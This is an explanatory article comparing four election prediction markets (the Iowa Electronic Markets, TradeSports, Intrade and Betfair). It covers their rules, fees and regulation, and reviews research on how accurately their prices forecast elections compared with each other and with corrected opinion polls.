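# The Iowa Electronic Markets compared with Intrade, TradeSports and Betfair

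## What were these markets, and how did their rules differ?

The Iowa Electronic Markets (IEM), TradeSports, Intrade and Betfair are exchanges where people have bet real money on elections. The IEM is a small non-profit project that the University of Iowa has run since 1988. The other three were commercial. TradeSports and Intrade belonged to the same group in Dublin, and both have closed. Betfair is a London betting company founded in 2000. All four are examples of prediction markets, where people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event, so prices can serve as forecasts. Economists and political scientists have used these prices to forecast elections and have compared them with opinion polls. But the exchanges had different limits, charges and customers, and their presidential contracts did not always pay on the same event.

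### Contracts and prices

A winner-takes-all contract pays a fixed sum, here $1, if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, give the example of a trader who pays 40 cents for a contract on a candidate. The trader gains 60 cents if the candidate wins and loses the 40 cents otherwise. The trader can also sell the contract before the election, and selling at 60 cents makes a profit of 20 cents whatever the result.

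A vote-share contract pays in proportion to a candidate's share of the vote. If the candidate wins 44 percent of the vote, the contract is worth 44 cents, and a trader who paid 40 cents gains 4 cents. The IEM began with this type. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) reports that its 1988 contract paid 2.5 cents for each percentage point of the popular vote won by George Bush, Michael Dukakis or others.

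The price of a vote-share contract is read as the expected share, and the price of a winner-takes-all contract as a probability. The second reading can be justified if traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain. If an event has probability q, a contract that pays $1 if it happens is worth q dollars on average. Risk-neutral traders buy below q and sell above it, and enough of them will push the price to q. But a risk-averse trader whose job depends on one party holding power might pay more than q for a contract on the other party, as insurance. Wolfers and Zitzewitz accept risk neutrality as a working assumption because the stakes in these markets are usually small.

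A weaker assumption gives a similar result. In a later paper, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*, work out how many contracts a risk-averse trader with logarithmic utility will want:

x = w(e − p) / (p(1 − p))

Here w is the trader's wealth, e is the trader's estimate of the probability and p is the price. A negative x means selling. If every trader follows this rule, purchases equal sales only when p is the traders' average estimate, weighted by wealth. For example, if traders who estimate 0.5 hold $100 and traders who estimate 0.7 hold $300, the price settles at 0.65. So the price can still be read as the traders' probability, but it is only as good as their beliefs.

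Prices can also be systematically wrong. The best-known pattern is the favourite-longshot bias, in which prices are too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones. Where this bias exists, events priced at 5 cents happen less than 5% of the time.

### How traders meet

All four exchanges kept an order book, a list of standing offers to buy (bids) and sell (asks) with the quantity at each price, rather than setting prices as a bookmaker does. A trader can either add an offer to the list and wait (a limit order) or accept the best offer already there. Offers at better prices trade first, and on the IEM, offers at the same price trade in order from oldest to newest.

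An Intrade order book recorded in *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets* (Rothschild and Pennock, 2014) shows the mechanism. On the afternoon of 16 August 2012, the best bid for Barack Obama to win the presidency was $0.562 per $1 of payout. The lowest offers were 120 shares at $0.569 and 4,944 shares at $0.570. A buyer who wanted 1,000 shares at once would have bought the 120 and then 880 at $0.570, paying an average of just under 57 cents and barely moving the price.

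Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. In *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, Tetlock (2008) measured it on TradeSports by the spread between the best bid and the best ask, the quantity on offer near those prices (the depth), and the volume traded.

Liquidity also affects how much traders can earn from arbitrage, which means buying a contract on one exchange and selling an identical one at a higher price on another, for a profit that does not depend on the outcome. In an example from Rothschild and Pennock, a trader buys 100 shares on Betfair at $0.60 and sells 100 on Intrade at $0.70. The gross profit is $10 whether or not the event happens. If it does happen, Betfair takes $2 of that profit, a 5 percent commission on the $40 won there. Such trades should pull the exchanges' prices for the same bet together, but gaps could last for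 months.

### The Iowa Electronic Markets

Faculty at the university's Tippie College of Business run the IEM for research and teaching. New contracts enter the market in bundles. In a winner-takes-all market, a trader pays the exchange $1 for a bundle of one contract on every possible outcome, and exactly one of those contracts will pay $1. The exchange therefore "neither gains nor loses money by issuing contracts", according to *Objects Traded in the IEM*, a page of the IEM's Trader's Manual. The trader can then sell the unwanted contracts to other people. *Results from a Dozen Years of Election Futures Markets Research*, by Berg, Forsythe and colleagues, describes a trading screen that showed only the best bid, the best ask and the last price, and not the quantities behind them.

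The exchange has been able to operate in the United States because of two no-action letters from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures and options. In such a letter, a regulator's staff state that they will not recommend enforcement as long as an activity stays within agreed conditions. In the first letter, the CFTC (1992) relied on the university's description of a small academic venture, where traders would mainly be students and faculty and all investments so far had been well under $500. A broader letter replaced it on 18 June 1993. According to the CFTC's *Concept Release on the Appropriate Regulatory Treatment of Event Contracts*, staff issued the 1993 letter without asserting jurisdiction over the market. One condition of the arrangement was a cap of $500 per trader, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz argue limits the market's depth and possibly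 its efficiency.

Berg and colleagues put the average investment at less than a tenth of the cap, and trading in the vote-share market on the 1992 presidential election totaled only $21,445. The traders were unrepresentative of voters. They were overwhelmingly male, well educated and well paid, with an average age close to 30, and they did not have to be eligible to vote.

The IEM is still open. It lists contracts on company earnings and stock returns as well as politics, and some of its markets are for classes only. Its *Index Returns Market*, for example, is open only to students enrolled in a course that uses it. In July 2025 the IEM opened two markets on the congressional elections of November 2026. The IEM's *2026 U.S. House Control Winner-Takes-All Market* (2025) has three contracts, each paying $1 for a different number of Republican seats: more than 220, 218 to 220, or 217 or fewer.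 The other market, due to close on 24 January 2027, has four contracts for the possible combinations of party control in the House and Senate and a fifth for any other result.

Trading in the combined market was very thin nine months before the vote. The Iowa Electronic Markets' *Market Information* page for 31 January 2026 listed a best bid of 51 cents and a best ask of 73.5 cents for a Democratic House with a Republican Senate, which could be read as any probability between 51% and 73.5%. Only 1,297 bundles were in circulation, so the whole market would pay out $1,297.

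### TradeSports and Intrade

Accounts of the two Dublin exchanges, Intrade and TradeSports, disagree on dates. Intrade started in 1999. TradeSports acquired it in 2003, and from 2004 the combined business was called Trade Exchange Network (TEN). This fits Wolfers and Zitzewitz's 2006 description of Intrade as the politics-only subsidiary of TradeSports. In 2007 the owners split the business again. A new company, Intrade The Prediction Market Limited, took over Intrade.com, and a separate one kept the TradeSports site until it closed in 2008. However, Vaughan Williams and Reade (2016) write in *Forecasting Elections* that Intrade incorporated TradeSports in 2008, and Rothschild and Pennock describe TradeSports as a sports-betting operation that Intrade shut down. Most likely, the two came under common ownership in 2003 and only the Intrade name was left after 2008.

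Researchers also confuse TradeSports and Intrade. A 2004 study by Servan-Schreiber and co-authors compared a play-money exchange with a real-money one on American football games. Wolfers and Zitzewitz call the real-money exchange TradeSports, while Vaughan Williams and Reade call it Intrade. Wolfers co-authored the study, so the name TradeSports comes from someone who worked on it.

Findings about Intrade and TradeSports are best treated as evidence about one business. They are also often not about politics. In the TradeSports data that Tetlock collected between 2003 and 2006, roughly 70 percent of contracts concerned sport, 25 percent finance and under 5 percent everything else, including elections.

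TradeSports contracts paid $10. The exchange charged up to 4 cents, or 0.4 percent of that, each time a contract changed hands and again at expiry, so a complete trade cost up to 8 cents. From 9 November 2004 it dropped the charge for limit orders that waited in the order book. Intrade also charged per trade at first, but by 2012 it charged a flat $5 a month instead.

Intrade's decline began on 26 November 2012, when the American regulator, the CFTC (2012), sued Intrade and TEN for offering options to US customers outside a regulated exchange and accused TEN of violating a 2005 cease-and-desist order. The complaint's examples, quoted in WGBH's *All Bets Are Off* (2012), were contracts on economic figures, gold and currency prices, and acts of war, but not elections. The same day, Intrade told its US customers to empty their accounts.

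After losing much of its customer base, the company found irregularities in its books and froze all accounts in March 2013, and it never resumed trading. Rothschild and Pennock write that it refunded everyone in full that November, although a notice on its website in August 2014 still gave the end of that year as the date for closing accounts and returning money. The lawsuit continued after trading ended, and a federal judge ruled for the regulator in July 2015. The CFTC's *Release Number 7758-18* (2018) records a penalty of $3 million.

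### Betfair

Betfair's customers bet in pounds at quoted odds, while Intrade's bought shares in dollars, but the two forms are equivalent. At decimal odds of 1.58, a winning stake of £1 returns £1.58, so a payout of £1 requires a stake of £1/1.58, or about 63 pence. "Backing" an outcome is equivalent to buying shares in it, and "laying" it is equivalent to selling them.

Betfair takes its commission from winnings. In 2012 the rate started at 5 percent and fell to 2 percent for the busiest customers, while a few very successful customers paid extra charges. Betfair barred US residents, so the people betting on American elections there were mostly European.

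Betfair was by far the largest of the four. Rothschild and Pennock report that customers matched more than $50 million in bets on some single events. They give its revenue for the 2012 financial year as $389.7 million, but Betfair reported in pounds, so the dollar sign may be a mistake. Betfair stayed open after Intrade closed. Vaughan Williams and Reade describe its business as mainly sport, with a growing share of political events.

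### The rules side by side

The turnover figures below for the IEM and TradeSports come from Wolfers and Zitzewitz and date from 2004. Those for Intrade and Betfair are from 2012 and cover unusually popular events, so the row gives only an order of magnitude.

| | IEM | TradeSports | Intrade | Betfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and purpose | University of Iowa; research and teaching | Trade Exchange Network, Dublin; profit | Trade Exchange Network, then Intrade The Prediction Market Limited, Dublin; profit | Public company, London; profit |
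| Open | Since 1988 | Until 2008 | 1999 to March 2013 | Since 2000 |
| Position limit | $500 | Maximum possible loss held on deposit (2003–2006) | None | None |
| Fees | $5 once, to open an account (2025) | Up to 4 cents per $10 contract, each way (2003–2006) | $5 a month (2012) | 5% of winnings, falling to 2% (2012) |
| Currency | US dollars | US dollars | US dollars | Pounds |
| Who could trade | The public; some markets for students only | US and other traders | US and other traders; no US traders after the 2012 suit | No US residents (2012) |
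| Turnover | Tens of thousands of dollars per event (2004) | Hundreds of thousands of dollars per event (2004) | Over 7.5 million $10 contracts on Obama and Romney (2012) | Over $50 million on single events (2012) |

Trading on a presidential race could far exceed the typical figure. The TradeSports contract on George W. Bush's re-election and the opposing contract on John Kerry together drew over $15 million in a year and a half, about $3 million of it on election day.

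The exchanges' fees burdened different kinds of traders. A trader who bought a $10 contract at $6 and held it to the end paid TradeSports at most 8 cents in fees. For the same bet, Betfair charged 20 cents at its top rate if the trader won and no fee if the trader lost. Intrade's monthly charge came to $60 a year, which was a heavy fee for someone with a few hundred dollars at stake but trivial for a large account.

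### Popular vote or presidency

The IEM's presidential winner-takes-all contract pays on the popular vote, while the main contracts on Intrade and Betfair paid on who won the presidency. The candidate with the most votes nationwide can lose the presidency, because winning requires a majority in the Electoral College, which is chosen state by state.

In most US presidential elections, the same candidate wins the popular vote and the presidency. In 2000 Al Gore won the popular vote but George W. Bush became president, so the IEM's contract on Gore paid $1 and its contract on Bush paid nothing. Scoring the IEM's prices for that year by who became president therefore tests them against the wrong event. The same problem arose in 2016, when Hillary Clinton won the popular vote but Donald Trump became president. The IEM had again used the popular vote, according to an announcement by Iowa Now, the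 University of Iowa's news site.

The rule also means that a price difference between exchanges does not necessarily show that either price was wrong. If a candidate traded at 60 cents on the IEM and 55 on Intrade, both prices could be right, since a candidate may be more likely to win the most votes than to win the presidency. Buying one contract and selling the other would not be arbitrage, because both sides of the trade could lose if different candidates won the popular vote and the presidency. A closer comparison is possible for 2004, when TradeSports listed a separate contract on whether Bush would win the popular vote, as the IEM did.

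## Which market forecast more accurately?

In their 2004 survey for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz examined the accuracy of both the IEM and TradeSports, but on different questions.

### Separate tests of the IEM and TradeSports

In the last week before each of the four presidential elections from 1988 to 2000, prices of the IEM's vote-share contracts differed from each party's actual share of the two-party vote by an average of about 1.5 percentage points. The final Gallup poll was off by an average of 2.1 points in the same elections. The IEM's advantage is only suggestive, because it is just 0.6 of a point over four elections against a single polling firm. The IEM's error also shrank as election day approached and traders took in new information.

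Wolfers and Zitzewitz's evidence on TradeSports comes mostly from contracts on war and finance. One contract paid $100 if Saddam Hussein lost power by the end of June 2003. Its price moved closely with the oil price and with a journalist's estimates of the probability of war, though it seems to have reacted to news slightly later than larger financial markets did. Agreement with other forecasts does not guarantee accuracy. TradeSports also listed contracts on whether weapons of mass destruction would be found in Iraq, and they conclude that the traders were as easily misled as the general public.

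A more precise test used the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices, which closed at 985 on 23 July 2003. TradeSports listed contracts that paid $100 if the index ended the year in a given range. Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared these with S&P 500 options traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, a far larger market. An option's payoff depends on the level of the index, so the prices of options with different strike prices imply a price for each range.

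| S&P 500 at the end of 2003 | Implied by Chicago options ($) | TradeSports bid ($) | TradeSports ask ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 600 to 699 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 700 to 799 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 800 to 899 | 13 | 14 | 19 |
| 900 to 999 | 30.5 | 25 | 30 |
| 1,000 to 1,099 | 33.3 | 28 | 33 |
| 1,100 to 1,199 | 13.2 | 11 | 16 |
| 1,200 and over | 2.5 | 2 | 6 |

The index would have had to fall 39 percent in just over five months to be under 600. TradeSports traders bid $5 and asked $8 for the contract on that outcome, while options implied a price of $1. The range from 600 to 699 was also overpriced, and the two ranges around the current level were slightly underpriced, a pattern known as the favourite-longshot bias. The evidence for this bias is weaker for a large rise, because the option-implied price for 1,200 and over was between the TradeSports bid and ask.

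A trader could have sold the lowest range on TradeSports for $5 and bought the equivalent in Chicago for about $1, gaining about $4 whatever happened. But TradeSports required sellers to deposit their maximum loss, which was $95 here, so the return was only about 4 percent before fees. That may help explain why the opportunity lasted for most of the summer. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found similar patterns in contracts on oil, gold and exchange rates, and suggest the bias is stronger on smaller exchanges.

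We can't rank the exchanges from these results, because Wolfers and Zitzewitz did not test the IEM on unlikely financial outcomes or TradeSports on vote shares. They mention Betfair only as an example of a commercial exchange and give no data from it.

### A test of three exchanges

Vaughan Williams and Reade come closest to a direct comparison. They collected prices from the IEM, Betfair and Intrade and scored all three the same way, but the samples were very different. The last row of the table below totals their counts for contracts on the winner of the 2008 presidential race, excluding vote-share contracts.

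| | IEM | Betfair | Intrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 45,590 | 228,264 | 441,054 |
| Unit | One contract on one day | One trade | One trade (2008); one contract on one day (2004) |
| National presidential races | 2000, 2004, 2008 | 2004, 2008 | 2008 |
| Other contests | Control of Congress, party nominations, some Senate and mayoral races | Party nominations, 15 states in the 2008 presidential race | States in the 2004 and 2008 presidential races, Senate and governor races, miscellaneous questions |
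| Share of observations on the 2008 presidential winner | 4% | 42% | 80% |

Their simplest measure is the share of correct calls, meaning observations where the candidate with the highest price goes on to win. A correct call counts the same whether the favourite was priced at 51 cents or 95 cents.

They assess bias by averaging the forecast errors and by running a calibration regression, which fits a straight line relating outcomes to prices:

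outcome = α + β × price + error

The outcome is 1 if the candidate wins and 0 otherwise. If α is 0 and β is 1, contracts win as often as their prices imply, so those priced at 30 cents win 30 percent of the time. A slope (β) above 1 indicates favourite-longshot bias, in which prices are too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones. A slope below 1 indicates the reverse.

Precision is the variance of the errors around the fitted line, so a lower figure is better. It resembles an average squared error, except that it ignores any bias the line can correct. It also depends on which contests an exchange lists, and an exchange with many one-sided contests will look more precise. Even with perfect calibration, the error variance is 0.25 for contracts priced at 50 cents and 0.09 for those priced at 90 cents.

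Across all contests and dates, the share of correct calls was 85.5 percent on Betfair and 84.0 percent on Intrade. On the IEM it was 83.5 percent for vote-share contracts and 79.8 percent for winner-takes-all contracts. Betfair had the best record from 30 weeks before an election onwards, but the gaps narrowed towards the end. In the last ten weeks, the IEM and Intrade did not differ significantly. In the last three weeks, Betfair was significantly better than Intrade but not significantly better than the IEM's winner-takes-all contracts.

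Differences between types of contest were much larger. The share of Betfair's calls on individual states that were correct rose from almost zero 20 weeks before the election to 90 percent in the final week. Even in the final week, only about half the calls were correct for Intrade's miscellaneous contracts, such as one on whether the *Los Angeles Times* would release a particular video by a set date.

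No exchange did consistently better on average error. Errors fluctuated more on Betfair and Intrade than on the IEM, but largely cancelled out over the year before an election. The regressions are more informative. The IEM columns below cover only winner-takes-all contracts.

| Time before the election | IEM slope | Betfair slope | Intrade slope | IEM error variance | Betfair error variance | Intrade error variance |
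|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final week | 0.868 | 1.130 | 1.003 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.127 |
| 2 to 10 weeks | 0.943 | 1.422 | 1.136 | 0.121 | 0.076 | 0.150 |
| 11 to 40 weeks | 0.831 | 1.301 | 1.289 | 0.141 | 0.113 | 0.079 |
| All dates | 0.842 | 1.189 | 1.044 | 0.139 | 0.113 | 0.102 |

According to the lines fitted to all dates, candidates priced at 80 cents won about 89 percent of the time on Betfair, 82 percent on Intrade and 76 percent on the IEM. So favourites were underpriced on Betfair and overpriced on the IEM.

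Across all dates combined, Intrade had the slope closest to 1 and the lowest error variance, but no exchange led on both measures in any of the three periods. In the final week, Intrade's slope was almost exactly 1, but its errors varied the most. The IEM had the slope closest to 1 in the two earlier periods. Betfair's errors varied the least in the last ten weeks, although its forecasts were strongly biased.

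Vaughan Williams and Reade suggest that favourite-longshot bias helps explain why Betfair and Intrade predicted more winners correctly, since favourites there won more often than their prices implied. But the bias cannot explain a difference between exchanges on the same race, because a candidate priced at 60 cents on one and 70 cents on another is the favourite on both. The difference must come from races where the exchanges had different favourites, or from the exchanges being compared on different sets of races.

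The regression results for the IEM's vote-share contracts are harder to use. About three-fifths of those observations come from a 2004 market that ran until the Democratic convention. Wolfers and Zitzewitz explain that its contracts paid nothing unless the named Democrat won the nomination. In January 2004, the contract on John Kerry's vote share cost 34.4 cents, which reflected a 68.6 percent chance of nomination and an expected vote share of 50.1 percent if he was nominated. Treating 34.4 cents as a forecast of Kerry's vote share would make the market look badly biased. The published variances are also inconsistent. The variance is 0.042 for all dates but about 0.13 or 0.14 for each of the separate periods, even though these contain most of the same observations.

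### The 2008 presidential race

The 2008 presidential race is essentially the only contest with comparable data from all three exchanges. Vaughan Williams and Reade plot the winner-takes-all prices for its last 900 days. On the IEM, the Democrats were the favourites throughout, at about 85 cents or higher in the final days. Betfair's prices moved similarly, with a slightly larger Democratic lead. The race looked closer on Intrade, where the parties were level two years before the election. Their prices there also overlapped briefly about 50 days before the election, probably because one trader was manipulating the market. Otherwise the three series moved together for long periods, and the Democratic lead grew on all of them in the last 50 days.

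Betfair's share of correct calls was 99.8 percent for the 2008 election and 95.3 percent in its separate market on the next president. Intrade's was 88.1 percent, which is probably more fairly compared with Betfair's lower figure, since most of Intrade's trades were on named individuals. The IEM's share must have been close to 100 percent, because the Democrats always led there. The IEM was the smallest exchange and Betfair the largest, but they picked the winner about equally consistently in the one race that all three covered.

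The IEM's overall record on presidential races was much worse, with 72.3 percent of calls correct for winner-takes-all contracts. Because the Democrats led throughout 2008, nearly all the wrong calls must have come from 2000 and 2004. Vaughan Williams and Reade rightly score the 2000 race by the popular vote. Betfair's sample omits that race, and Intrade's has no national contract from 2000 or 2004, so the IEM's lower score may reflect harder elections.

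Even the 2008 comparison rests on a single outcome. Suppose Barack Obama had a 60 percent chance of winning on some day in the campaign. Because he won, the correct price of 60 cents would have a squared error of 0.16, while a price of 65 cents, which was too high, would have a smaller error of 0.12. Repeating the comparison on 900 days does not solve this problem, because every score depends on the same result.

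The regressions nevertheless treat each observation as independent, which is why Intrade's slope has a t-statistic of 516, when about 2 usually counts as significant. Vaughan Williams and Reade note that their confidence bands differ in width mainly because the IEM supplies one observation per contract per day, while the other exchanges often supply hundreds or thousands of trades. *How to Forecast an Election* (2014), an earlier version of their paper, adds that the IEM's 2012 presidential market had no trades on several days about 28 weeks before the vote. Treating each election as one observation would give much wider margins of error, so Betfair's statistically significant lead over Intrade is weak evidence that Betfair was the better forecaster.

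### The effect of the $500 cap

The 2008 prices suggest that a market with a $500 cap can still produce forecasts similar to those of much larger exchanges. However, the IEM might not have done this alone, because Intrade displayed its latest prices to every visitor to its website and IEM traders could have copied them. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the cap, because the IEM differed from the other exchanges in its traders, fees and contracts as well.

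Research on the 2024 election compares newer exchanges with and without caps on how much each trader can invest, and the results conflict. PredictIt, a political exchange, limited each trader to $850 per contract, while its larger rivals Kalshi and Polymarket did not. *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) studied more than 2,500 markets on these three exchanges and the IEM. On the eve of the election, 93 percent of PredictIt's markets were correct, against 78 percent of Kalshi's and 67 percent of Polymarket's. Kalshi and Polymarket listed more contracts on obscure questions, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech. But Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that PredictIt was still more accurate after Clinton and Huang adjusted for the type of market, and that markets with more trading were no more accurate.

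Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, found the opposite for the national presidential race. The average daily squared error was 0.219 for PredictIt and 0.166 to 0.185 for four markets without caps, including Betfair. This result also depends on one outcome, Donald Trump's win. The scores correspond roughly to a price for Trump of 53 cents on PredictIt and 57 to 59 cents on the other four, so the markets that gave him a better chance scored better.

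Crane and Strumpf argue that a cap might matter because it stops traders who are mainly after profit from growing large enough to set the price. On Kalshi, traders who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93 percent of the volume, and whether they backed Trump or Kamala Harris was unrelated to the politics of their home areas. In PredictIt's 2016 presidential market, by contrast, registered Republicans placed 58 percent of their shares on Trump, while registered Democrats placed 36 percent of theirs on him.

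However, low trading volume can also make forecasts less accurate in markets without a cap. Kalshi opened 24 contracts on individual House districts six days before the 2024 election, and they attracted less than $250,000 in total. Their average squared error was 0.241, worse than the 0.192 for a poll-based forecasting model. The IEM had both a cap and very little trading, so the two effects cannot be separated using its record. The cap directly restricted few traders, since most invested far less than the limit, but those few may have been the most willing to bet against a wrong price.

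## Do market prices beat polls once both are corrected for bias?

The claim that election markets beat polls rests mainly on evidence from the IEM. The largest comparison is *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (2008), by Berg, Nelson and Rietz, three of the exchange's directors. It compares 964 national polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with the IEM's vote-share price on each poll's last day of interviewing. The price was closer to the result 74 percent of the time. Its average error was 1.82 percentage points, against 3.37 for the polls.

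The IEM's advantage was larger early in the campaign. More than 100 days before the election, its average error was 2.65 points and the polls' was 4.49. In the last five days, the errors were 1.11 and 1.62. The IEM did best between 66 and 100 days before the vote, when most party conventions took place. Conventions usually lift a party's poll numbers temporarily, but IEM prices showed little sign of this. Comparing the IEM with an average of the five latest polls reduced its success rate only from 74 to 71 percent, so random error in single polls does not explain the result. But the 964 comparisons cover just five elections, and in 1988 the IEM's advantage was not statistically significant.

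### Correcting the polls

Erikson and Wlezien accept these figures but argue the comparison is unfair. A poll measures how people would vote today, while a price is a forecast of the election result. Leads in the polls tend to shrink, and early polls tend to understate support for the party that holds the presidency. An informed reader would therefore not treat a 60–40 lead in May as a forecast of 60 percent of the vote.

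They corrected the polls using elections back to 1952. For each of the last 200 days of a campaign, they fitted a line relating the incumbent party's final vote to its share in the latest poll:

vote − 50 = α + β × (poll − 50)

The slope β was below 0.4 at 200 days before the election and rose to about 0.8 by the end of the campaign. With a slope of 0.4 and α at zero, a poll share of 60 percent becomes a forecast of 54 percent. In the summer α was usually positive, which offsets some of the polls' understatement of the incumbent party's support. Each forecast used only earlier elections to estimate α and β, so an observer could have made it at the time.

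The table gives average errors in percentage points, counting each day of the campaign once.

| Election | IEM vote-share price | Latest poll, uncorrected | Latest poll, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 3.93 | 5.55 | 2.86 |
| 1992 | 5.68 | 7.06 | 4.21 |
| 1996 | 1.01 | 5.32 | 1.76 |
| 2000 | 0.84 | 3.08 | 1.16 |
| 2004 | 0.89 | 1.52 | 0.79 |
| All | 2.41 | 4.46 | 2.13 |

The corrected polls were closer to the election result than the IEM on 55 percent of days. Averaging a week of corrected polls raised this to 63 percent and cut their error to 1.7 points. The IEM did worse overall because of 1988 and 1992, when the exchange was new. In 1996 and 2000 it beat the latest corrected poll.

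Berg and colleagues give three reasons for using uncorrected polls: many forecasting problems have no long history of polls to learn from, experts disagree about the best correction, and the public sees uncorrected polls. These are good reasons to compare the IEM with published polls, but they are not evidence that its traders knew more than someone who reads polls carefully.

Erikson and Wlezien also converted their corrected polls into probabilities and compared them with the IEM's winner-takes-all prices from 1992 to 2004. The polls were closer to the outcome on 87 percent of days. In 1996 the polls' average error was 0.08, against 0.29 for the IEM, where traders gave Bob Dole a much better chance than the polls implied.

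This result is weaker than it looks, because the test scored forecasts by their absolute distance from the outcome, which rewards overconfidence. If a candidate has a 75 percent chance of winning, an honest forecast of 75 percent has an expected error of 0.375, while a forecast of 100 percent has an expected error of 0.25. Four elections are too few to show whether the IEM's traders were too cautious or the poll-based forecasts were overconfident.

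Erikson and Wlezien saw no need to correct prices, since a price is already a forecast, but they tried it for the vote-share market. They corrected each election's prices with a line fitted to the other four elections. The corrected polls were still closer to the result on 64 percent of days, or 62 percent when they corrected the polls in the same way. So polls beat the IEM even with both corrected, although each price correction used only four elections, some of them later than the one being forecast. Erikson and Wlezien did not correct the winner-takes-all prices, even though they concluded that those prices overvalued unlikely winners.

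### Why favourites are underpriced

In *Forecasting Elections: Comparing Prediction Markets, Polls, and Their Biases*, Rothschild (2009) replied that the favourite-longshot bias in market prices is as systematic as the biases in polls, so a fair test should correct both.

Part of the bias comes from the cost of trading. Rothschild (2015), in *Combining forecasts for elections*, gives the example of a trader who thinks a candidate has a 95 percent chance of winning, 100 days before the vote. If tying up the money costs 2 cents per contract and fees cost 3 cents, the trader will pay at most 90 cents.

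Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, explain why waiting for a contract to pay out costs sellers less than buyers when the price is high. If a $1 contract trades at 80 cents, a buyer ties up 80 cents and a seller only 20. If both want a 10 percent return for waiting, the buyer needs an expected payout of 88 cents and buys only if the chance of winning is above 88 percent. The seller needs an expected payout of 22 cents and sells only if that chance is below 78 percent. Traders with estimates between 78 and 88 percent stay out, and most of them think the contract is worth more than 80 cents. This removes more buyers than sellers, so the price falls. For contracts below 50 cents, the same process pushes the price up.

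Bettors may also favour longshots because they enjoy a small chance of a large prize or because they overestimate small probabilities. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, tested these explanations on horse racing by checking whether models that explained bets on a single winner could also explain bets on combinations of horses. The evidence supported misjudged probabilities over a taste for risk.

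### Correcting the prices

Rothschild used a correction that Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz had proposed in 2007, based on presidential betting markets from 1880 to 2004:

probability = Φ(1.64 × Φ⁻¹(price))

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability to the matching z. The formula uses Φ⁻¹ to convert the price to a z-value, multiplies it by 1.64 and uses Φ to convert the result back to a probability.

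- For a price of 0.60, Φ⁻¹ gives 0.253. Multiplying by 1.64 gives 0.415, and Φ(0.415) is about 0.66.
- For a price of 0.85, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.036. Multiplying by 1.64 gives 1.700, and Φ(1.700) is about 0.955.

A price of 0.50 stays the same because its z-value is zero. Longshots move down as far as favourites move up, so 0.15 becomes 0.045.

The correction improves forecasts only where the bias is large enough. The table compares the squared errors of the original and corrected forecasts for candidates priced at 85 cents.

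| | Forecast of 0.85 | Forecast of 0.955 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error if the candidate wins | 0.0225 | 0.0020 |
| Squared error if the candidate loses | 0.7225 | 0.9120 |
| Average if 85 in 100 such candidates win | 0.1275 | 0.1385 |
| Average if 95 in 100 such candidates win | 0.0575 | 0.0475 |

A price of 0.85 and its corrected value score equally if such favourites win about 90 percent of the time, halfway between the two forecasts. The correction improves the score only if they win more often than that.

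### Rothschild's test on the 2008 elections

Rothschild compared polls with Intrade prices in 50 state presidential races and 24 Senate races over the last 130 days of the 2008 campaign. Intrade was the only exchange with markets on all the presidential and Senate races. As Intrade's forecast, Rothschild used the midpoint between the best bid and best ask at noon, or the last sale price if the two were more than five points apart.

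The test included two poll-based forecasts. Rothschild built one of them in three steps:

1. Fit a trend line through all the polls in a race so far, to estimate the current state of opinion.
2. Convert this into an expected vote share using a line fitted to earlier elections, as Erikson and Wlezien did.
3. Assume that the actual vote will follow a normal distribution around the expected share, and calculate the probability that it exceeds 50 percent.

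The other came from FiveThirtyEight, the website Nate Silver launched in March 2008. It weighted polls by pollster, sample size and recency, adjusted them for national trends, and added demographic and historical data where polls were scarce. It then ran 10,000 simulations to estimate each candidate's chance of winning.

Rothschild compared the forecasts mainly by squared error, because on the eve of the election each had the right favourite in almost every race, so counting correct calls would not show which was more accurate. On average, uncorrected Intrade prices were slightly less accurate than FiveThirtyEight. They did well early on, when staying closer to 50% avoided large errors, but fell behind later because they were still too low for near-certain winners.

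Correcting the prices reversed the ranking. In the presidential races, corrected Intrade had a significantly lower squared error than the poll-based forecasts until mid-September, and it finished slightly ahead of FiveThirtyEight. Rothschild's poll forecast did better in the middle of the campaign, when both Intrade and FiveThirtyEight overreacted to the Republicans' rise after their convention. In the Senate races, corrected Intrade was not significantly better than FiveThirtyEight and was about level with Rothschild's poll forecast.

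Rothschild also tested whether each forecast contained information that the other lacked, by fitting this equation:

probability of a win = Φ(β₀ + β₁ × Φ⁻¹(Intrade) + β₂ × Φ⁻¹(polls))

A larger coefficient means the best combined forecast gives that source more weight. The table shows β₁ and β₂ with each poll-based forecast in turn. An asterisk marks significance at the 5 percent level.

| Observations | Corrected Intrade | Rothschild's polls | Corrected Intrade | FiveThirtyEight |
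|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.253* | 0.451* | 0.981* | 0.846 |
| Before Labor Day (early September) | 1.407* | 0.267 | 1.170 | 0.514 |
| Excluding those where both forecasts were above 90% | 1.153* | 0.357 | 0.960* | 0.774 |

Rothschild concludes that a joint forecast should rely heavily on Intrade and might be just as accurate without the polls. The comparison with the home-made poll forecast supports this, but the comparison with FiveThirtyEight is much less clear. Across all observations, the coefficients of 0.981 and 0.846 have standard errors of 0.418 and 0.456, which are too large to show which source deserved more weight. The early comparison also uses little data, because Rothschild had only 14 sets of FiveThirtyEight's presidential forecasts, most of them from late in the campaign.

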